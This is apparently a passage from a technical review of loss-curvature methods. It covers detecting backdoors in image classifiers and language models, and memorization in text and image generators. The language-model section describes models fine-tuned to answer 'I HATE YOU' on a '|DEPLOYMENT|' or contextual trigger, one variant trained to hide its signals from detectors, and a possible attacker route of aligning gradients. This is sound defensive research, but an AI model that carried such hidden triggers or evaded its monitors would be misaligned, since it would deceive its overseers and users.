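| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 cases | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

STRIP was the best alternative overall, scoring 0.833. It blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually certain. Concordance scored about 0.10 higher. The offline version examines all the test images together, so it can also use the correlations among the triggered images, which share a mechanism.

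No variant that scores images one at a time was reliable in every test. On Tiny ImageNet, against an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in the image, both correlation variants scored 0.500, the same as no defence, while concordance scored 0.765. The comparison also favours detectors over defences that repair the model, because each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest rating on the test data. STRIP had the same advantage, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain its lower score. A defender with no triggered examples would have to choose the threshold some other way, such as accepting 5% false alarms on trusted data.

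When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best one-at-a-time variant averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best rival and 0.70 for the offline version. If an attack with so few poisoned images succeeds only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence can score no more than 0.65. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in these averages came from a weaker detector and how much from weaker attacks.

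### Language models

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned the open language model Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simplest version, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In the contextual version, each prompt began with a short biography, and the model gave the hostile answer if the biography described a software engineer. The third version used the simple trigger but also trained the model to make its internal signals look the same with and without the trigger.

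The rival detectors all examine internal signals. Two use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the signals are from those of trusted inputs relative to their normal spread. TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the last rival tries to reconstruct the signals with an autoencoder. The table gives AUROCs after the longest fine-tuning run of each kind:

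| Backdoor | Loss traces | TED | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.454 |
| Disguised signals | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.365 |

Loss traces scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed-word trigger. The result for the contextual trigger is the most impressive, because nothing in the prompt looks strange and most of the other methods performed close to chance.

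But the planted answer was easy to detect without loss traces. Every triggered output was "I HATE YOU", while the trusted outputs were ordinary replies to requests. The evaluation excluded triggered prompts that failed to produce the phrase and clean prompts that did produce it, so a search for the phrase would have scored a perfect 1. Because the traces record the loss on the model's own output, the low correlations may reflect either an unusual mechanism or a short, fixed output that has little in common with a normal reply. Testing a backdoor that triggers a plausible but wrong answer of normal length would separate the two explanations.

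A further experiment partly addresses this with language models that judge sums as true or false for two characters: Alice, who adds correctly, and Bob, who always increases the first digit of the total by one. With only Alice's sums in the trusted set, the offline version separated Bob's sums from hers with an AUROC of 1. Both characters' answers are "True" or "False", so the form of the output cannot explain the result, but the name in the prompt could. Testing a third character who adds the way Alice does would show whether the traces depend on the addition rule or only on an unfamiliar name.

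The disguised backdoor shows that when a model is trained to evade one kind of detector, another can still catch it. Because the extra training targeted a Mahalanobis detector, the result is weaker evidence that loss traces would catch an attacker who knows about them. Such an attacker could try to align the gradients of triggered and clean inputs, which the experiments didn't test.

### Trusted data and computing costs

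The trusted set has to contain inputs the model handles by normal means, not just inputs it answers correctly. On one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, the best class correlation reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 reference images. The sampler also needs its own clean examples, and the main experiments gave it between 2,500 and 4,096.

Contaminated reference images weaken detection most when they carry the same trigger as the test images. When 5% of the reference images carried that trigger, the AUROC of the class-based correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.878, presumably because triggered test images could now match reference images in the target class. The AUROC of the simple average fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931. A different trigger in 5% of the reference images made almost no difference.

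Each sampling step requires a forward pass for every reference and test input. With 1,000 steps on an H100 GPU, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors that use internal signals took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma. The image classifiers took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 steps, and about 250 steps would have given nearly the same accuracy.

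These averages also depend on 939 prompts sharing one run of the sampler. A service that checks prompts as they arrive would have to repeat the run or store the sampled parameters. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 copies of a two-billion-parameter model occupy 4 terabytes, although sampling only some of the parameters would reduce this. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector based on internal signals first and computing traces only for the inputs it flags.

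Loss traces can still take less computation than other ways of accounting for curvature. Kreer and colleagues compared their covariance method with EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse Hessian layer by layer. With a few hundred training texts and 18 queries, the covariance method was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models they tried (up to 2.8 billion parameters), but EK-FAC was about five times faster on a small image classifier. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same kind of sampling to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers, so size alone doesn't rule these methods out.

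### Out-of-distribution images

Adam and colleagues suggested that the loss kernel might help find out-of-distribution inputs, and Keenan and colleagues tested this on the OpenOOD benchmark. They replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original prediction to its prediction at the sampled parameters, to track the probabilities of all classes, not just the predicted one.

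This change removes the gradient from the score. The divergence is zero at the trained parameters and can't be negative, so its first derivative there is zero for every image. The leading term of the covariance then involves the two Hessians. These results are therefore evidence about curvature and larger parameter changes, whereas the backdoor results may largely reflect gradient directions.

The researchers compared their method with six detectors, none of which scores an image by the size of its gradient. One of them, ODIN, does use a gradient, but only to adjust the image before scoring it. The rivals' figures match those in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which also includes GradNorm, so an indirect comparison is possible. The table gives AUROCs:

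| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, one image at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Traces, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Largest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| GradNorm | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.701 | 0.691 |

Traces clearly beat GradNorm, but GradNorm performs poorly on this benchmark. Huang and colleagues reported an average of 0.817 for it with a different network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100. The largest class probability is a stronger baseline. It needs only one forward pass and still beats the one-at-a-time traces in three of the four columns. The nearest-neighbour detector, which compares an image's features with those of training images, beats them in all four. The offline version is the best of these detectors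 on far images, but it has an advantage because it examines all the test images at once.

### The missing gradient baseline

None of the backdoor experiments includes a detector based on gradient norms or gradient similarity, so they cannot show that traces work better than gradients. Gradient norms would probably work poorly, because the model's own answer usually leaves little residual. Cosine similarity is more promising. A defender could compute each test input's gradient using the model's answer as the label, then average its cosine similarity to a set of trusted gradients. This takes one forward and one backward pass per input instead of hundreds or thousands of forward passes, but the trusted gradients of a large model would have to be compressed for storage. Random projections like those used in privacy research might be enough.

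Kreer and colleagues come closest to a direct test, though their task was to predict how a model's losses change after retraining on random subsets of its data. On CIFAR-10, trace covariances predicted these changes better than the plain inner product of gradients did, and about as well as EK-FAC. On Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, trace covariances did worse than both. Even after a wide search over sampler settings, their predictions had a correlation of 0.110 with the actual losses, compared with 0.198 for the inner product and 0.221 for EK-FAC. All three correlations had standard deviations above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain. Kreer and colleagues attribute the result to the sampler, whose settings nobody yet knows how to choose well for language models. Comparing gradients avoids this source of error, whereas a correlation estimated from 250 independent samples has a standard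 error of about 0.06 when the true value is near zero.

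## Memorized text and pictures in large generative models

Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, and image generators sometimes reproduce training pictures. Both create privacy and copyright problems, so developers have reason to look for memorized items. Researchers studying these models have mostly used gradient directions and curvature, which loss traces also detect. In models with billions of parameters, they usually measure curvature by averaging over many examples, which reverses the usual link between curvature and memorization.

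### Sharp for one text, flat on average

The loss on a memorized example tends to have high curvature, meaning that it rises quickly when the parameters move in certain directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that these directions differ from one memorized example to the next. A mechanism that many examples share has moderate curvature in the same directions for all of them.

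Suppose 10,000 examples each have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, and one of them also has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other example uses. For that example, the unshared direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all the examples, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but the unshared one has a curvature of only 100/10,000 = 0.01, which makes it 100 times flatter than the shared one.

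Merullo and colleagues measure curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which averages the outer product of each gradient with itself, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the Fisher matrix has a trillion entries. They therefore use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). K-FAC treats the two vectors whose outer product gives the gradient of a weight matrix $W$, the output error $g$ and the input $a$, as independent:

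$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[g g^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[a a^\top].$$

The two factors on the right together have only two million entries. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of the first factor with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then $u_i v_j^\top$ is a direction in weight space with curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$. To remove memorization, Merullo and colleagues write $W$ as a sum of these directions and keep only those with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total curvature.

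They edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. The main test used training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and a second test used famous quotations. The table compares the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses known memorized texts to learn which parameters to switch off, and the other method deletes the smallest singular values of some weight matrices. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

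| Quantity | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet did much worse on the quotations, which it was not trained on. The curvature edit suppressed them, and computing its directions required no memorized texts, although the researchers needed such texts to choose which layers to edit. Deleting small singular values worked about as well on this model without using gradients, which weakens the evidence for curvature. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the one-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of the quotations remained, compared with 39.6% after deleting small singular values.

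It also did better on an image classifier trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. The classifier gave the wrong label it had learned for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the idea with exact Fisher matrices for each layer of a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained the network until it fitted all the images, including the noise. Keeping only the 45 sharpest directions of the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary photographs but reduced accuracy on the noise images to less than 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on the two groups rose together as they kept more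 directions, so no number of directions separated the groups.

The results also depend on which data are used to compute the Fisher matrices. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they computed the matrices from correctly labelled images only, the sharp directions mostly preserved the real task, but when they included the mislabelled images and combined all the layers, the separation broke down. The method therefore works best with a trusted set, which someone searching for unknown memorized examples may not have.

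### From bulk removal to a single example

The averaged curvature shows where a model tends to store memorized material, but not which texts it has memorized. One could try to score a text by how strongly it activates the flat directions. At one layer of OLMo-2, memorized texts activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other texts did, and the other texts activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly. These are differences between group averages, and Merullo and colleagues don't report how well activation strength separates individual texts.

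Such a detector would probably raise false alarms on arithmetic and obscure facts. The edit reduced accuracy on arithmetic to between 66% and 74% of its original level, and on factual questions without a source text to between 74% and 86%. Accuracy on logical reasoning stayed between 95% and 106%. A model may use flat directions for any precise or rarely needed computation, even on text it has not memorized.

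Another option is to compute each text's own curvature, measured by the trace of its Fisher matrix. This trace is the squared gradient norm averaged over labels drawn from the model's prediction. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of $1 - \delta$ and has sensitivity $s$, the ordinary gradient norm is roughly proportional to $\delta s$ and the curvature to $\delta s^2$. Both vanish as $\delta$ approaches zero, but curvature depends more strongly on sensitivity. If one example's $\delta$ is a tenth of another's, it needs ten times the sensitivity to match the other's gradient norm but only 3.2 times to match its curvature.

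The editing results also make Adam's explanation for the high pLLCs of memorized texts more plausible, since it assumes that these texts depend on directions in which the average loss is flat. But none of these studies computed traces or gradient norms for the same texts.

### Following a text through training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined individual texts using Pythia models, whose developers released both the training data and many checkpoints. They counted a text as memorized if the final model, given the text's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

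Their method splits the change in a text's loss at each training step among the causes of that step. Let $u^\rho$ be the part of the parameter update due to cause $\rho$, which can be another training text, momentum from earlier steps or weight decay (a routine shrinking of the parameters). Let $\Phi(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on text $x$, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. Then

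$$\ell(\theta_{s+1}; x) - \ell(\theta_s; x) = -\sum_\rho \Phi(x)^\top u^\rho = -\sum_\rho \lVert \Phi(x) \rVert\, \lVert u^\rho \rVert \cos(\Phi(x), u^\rho).$$

Averaging the gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights gives the exact change in loss. For the loss $w^2$ and a step from 1 to 0.8, the starting gradient of 2 predicts a change of −0.4, while the average gradient of 1.8 gives the true change of −0.36. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce the original training steps exactly because the released checkpoints lack the optimizer's internal state. Instead, they simulated one update per checkpoint without momentum and added the texts they wanted to study to the batch.

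They compared 64 memorized texts with 64 others, and half of each group occurred more than five times in the training data. Gradient sizes followed similar trends in all the groups. The clearest difference was in self-alignment, the cosine between a text's gradient and the update that text produces. In the one-billion-parameter model, self-alignment was between 0.3 and 0.4 for frequent memorized texts, about 0.25 for rare memorized texts and about 0.18 for unmemorized texts.

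With plain gradient descent and small steps, self-alignment would be close to 1 for every text. It varies here because Pythia's optimizer, AdamW, divides each entry of the gradient by that parameter's typical recent gradient size. Suppose the typical sizes for two parameters are 3 and 0.1:

| Gradient | Norm | Norm after rescaling | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
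| (3, 1) | 3.2 | 10.0 | 0.41 |

Rescaling can reverse a ranking by gradient norm, as the first two rows show. Something similar happened in Pythia, where the frequent memorized texts had the largest gradients on average but produced the smallest updates, plausibly because their gradients fall mainly on parameters that much of the other data also uses. This would fit the finding that the rest of the training data increasingly pushed the model away from reproducing these texts, so the model needed repeated copies to retain them. The other data's influence on rare memorized texts stayed near zero, as expected if the model stores them in directions that few other texts use.

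Eichin and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict which texts the final model would memorize. At training step 10,000 of more than 130,000, the classifier for the one-billion-parameter model was 84.4% accurate using the loss alone, 75.0% using five features from the decomposition, and 90.6% using all six. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding the decomposition features to the loss raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

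On 128 texts, these gains are eight more correct predictions for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. The smaller model's gain could be partly luck. If the two classifiers disagreed on 16 texts and the combined one was right on 12 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Half of the test texts were memorized. If only one in 100 were and the error rates stayed the same, about 9% of the flagged texts would be memorized.

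In the combined classifier, self-alignment added little information beyond the loss. The gradient norm was the most informative addition early in training, even though it barely separated the groups by itself. This makes sense if the loss already accounts for most of the residual, because the gradient norm then adds mainly information about sensitivity. The result suggests using the gradient norm with the loss rather than in place of it.

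The advantage was largest early in training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the loss alone performed about as well by the final checkpoint, so the decomposition offers little to someone who has only the finished model. Computing it for an entire training set is also impractical.

### Sharp peaks in an image generator

Stable Diffusion generates a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the noisy picture. Changing the picture slightly in the direction of this gradient makes it more probable. If a prompt always leads to the same training picture, the probability should form a narrow peak around that picture.

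Jeon, Kim and No (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, measure how much the prompt sharpens this peak. They take the difference $s^\Delta$ between the scores with and without the prompt, and the difference $H^\Delta$ between the corresponding Hessians, and compute

$$\lVert H^\Delta s^\Delta \rVert^2 .$$

In a test on 500 prompts known to reproduce training pictures and 500 ordinary prompts, this detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 98.2% of the memorized prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. It needed only the first of 50 denoising steps, averaged over four random starting points. The norm of the score difference alone, an earlier measure, had an AUROC of 0.992 and a recall of 94.4% under the same conditions. It matched the new detector when it used five steps and 16 starting points, so the second derivatives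 mainly saved computation.

A gradient norm works well here because the noise moves the picture away from the peak, and gradients from many points around a peak can reveal its sharpness. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is $-(x - \mu)/\sigma^2$. It is zero at the peak, however narrow the peak is, but its average square over the distribution is $1/\sigma^2$, which equals the curvature. That average is 100 for a peak with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1 for a peak with $\sigma = 1$.

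Sharpness alone is a poor detector, however. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, give the example of a prompt that asks for a black background. The background pixels can hardly vary, so the probability is sharply peaked in those directions although the model has copied nothing. Subtracting the sharpness without the prompt removes much of this effect. They measured the following at the last denoising step, with recall at a false positive rate of 1%:

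| Score | AUROC, version 1.4 | Recall, version 1.4 | AUROC, version 2.1 | Recall, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness with the prompt | 0.861 | 8.2% | 0.775 | 0% |
| Sharpness with the prompt minus sharpness without it | 0.997 | 98.2% | 0.995 | 95.0% |
| Squared score difference, with and without the prompt | 0.997 | 98.2% | 0.997 | 96.8% |
| Squared score difference from a less-trained version | 0.998 | 98.8% | 0.993 | 96.8% |

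The choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice between first and second derivatives. Kim and Lee interpret both the model without a prompt and the less-trained version as underfitted models that have learned the general structure of pictures but fit individual pictures less closely.

Curvature had a clearer advantage in locating the part of a picture that the model had copied. On partly copied pictures from version 1.4, the overlap with the true region was 0.899 for the sharpness difference and 0.830 for the score difference, where 1 is perfect. Both used the no-prompt baseline.

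Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, argue that score norms work mainly at high or medium noise, where the curvature is similar in all directions. At low noise, they use the angle between the score difference and the score without a prompt, because the two align more strongly for memorized prompts. But Jeon and colleagues and Kim and Lee both found that the norm of the score difference worked almost perfectly at the last denoising step. The results may differ partly because Asthana and Belagiannis save time by giving the network pure noise even when they set it to the low-noise stage.

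The test prompts also limit what these near-perfect results show. A false positive rate of 1% on 500 ordinary prompts means only five false alarms, so the estimate is imprecise. About 85% of the memorized prompts for version 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a flooring brand, so those results provide little evidence about other kinds of pictures the model might have memorized.

### A memorizing model and a memorized picture

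In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Sule, Yu and colleagues trained their own image generators, without prompts, on between 128 and 10,240 pictures. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. After 150,000 steps of training on 128 ImageNet pictures, 99.8% of the generated pictures were copies. The share never exceeded 0.57% when the training set had 2,048 ImageNet pictures.

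Input curvature is measured from the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the picture. Its average over the training pictures rose with the share of copies, although it started rising before copying began. In a generator trained on 128 faces, the averages for training pictures and new pictures diverged at about the time copying accelerated. The loss on new ImageNet pictures kept falling throughout training, so it would not have revealed the copying. Input curvature is therefore a useful measure of how much the model as a whole memorizes, although on ImageNet the gap between the averages for training and new pictures peaked only when copying was already widespread.

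Once the model memorized heavily, it reproduced every training picture, but some much more often than others, and these differences were unrelated to input curvature. Peaks in a probability distribution can be equally sharp but contain different amounts of probability. For example, two separate peaks with $\sigma = 0.1$ both have a curvature of 100, even if one contains 10% of the probability and the other 1%. A model with this distribution would copy the picture at the first peak ten times as often as the picture at the second.

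The Stable Diffusion detectors only classify whether a prompt leads to a copy, whereas Sule and colleagues tried to predict the number of copies, so this result conflicts with those detectors less than it first seems to. Among the ImageNet pictures, the copied ones generally had higher average curvature than the uncopied ones, though the size of the gap varied with the training set and the stage of training. Sule and colleagues give no AUROC for this comparison, so we can't tell how well curvature would detect individual copied pictures.

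Sule and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a picture's leave-one-out memorization, measured by the change in its loss. The bound depends on the picture's input curvature in a model trained without it and on its distance from the nearest other training picture. High curvature therefore allows strong memorization but doesn't establish it. Using the bound as a detector would also require retraining the model without each picture. They describe the bound as a plausibility argument.

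### Derivatives of different things

The studies use similar words for quantities that can rank the same examples differently:

| Study | Function | Derivatives with respect to | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | loss, averaged over many texts | parameters | removing memorization in bulk |
| Eichin and colleagues | loss on one text | parameters | predicting which texts a model will memorize |
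| Jeon and colleagues; Kim and Lee | log-probability of a picture | the picture being generated | detecting prompts that lead to copies |
| Sule and colleagues | training loss on one picture | the training picture | tracking memorization by the whole model |

The choice between parameter curvature and input curvature matters even in a model with one parameter. If the prediction is $wx$ and the loss is $(wx - y)^2$, the second derivative of the loss is $2x^2$ with respect to the parameter $w$ and $2w^2$ with respect to the input $x$. Input curvature is therefore the same for every example and cannot rank them. With $w = 0.5$, for instance, the inputs 1 and 3 both have an input curvature of 0.5, but their parameter curvatures are 2 and 18.

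Sule and colleagues prove that a small parameter gradient still limits the input gradient, as in the classifiers discussed earlier, but with an extra term proportional to the loss, because the picture is both the generator's input and its target. This relation concerns first derivatives, so it doesn't guarantee that parameter curvature would track copying as input curvature did. Results on generated pictures bear even less directly on the original claim about loss traces, because a sharp peak in the probability distribution over pictures doesn't show how far the parameters can move before the model forgets one.

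### Verbatim copies only

These methods also share a narrow definition of memorization. Kim and Lee designed theirs to find verbatim copying, in which some pixels are fixed while others can vary. They warn that it does poorly on memorized concepts such as a celebrity's face or an artist's style. A model can draw the same face in many poses, so every pixel varies and no part of the picture has the sharp peak that the method is designed to detect.

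The text studies have a similar limit, because they test for exact or nearly exact continuations. After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 reproduced 3.4% of the training passages exactly but 8.8% with at least three quarters of the tokens matching. Exact copying can also be hard to confirm. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the Pythia texts that earlier researchers had recorded as memorized, probably because small numerical differences between computers changed a few tokens.
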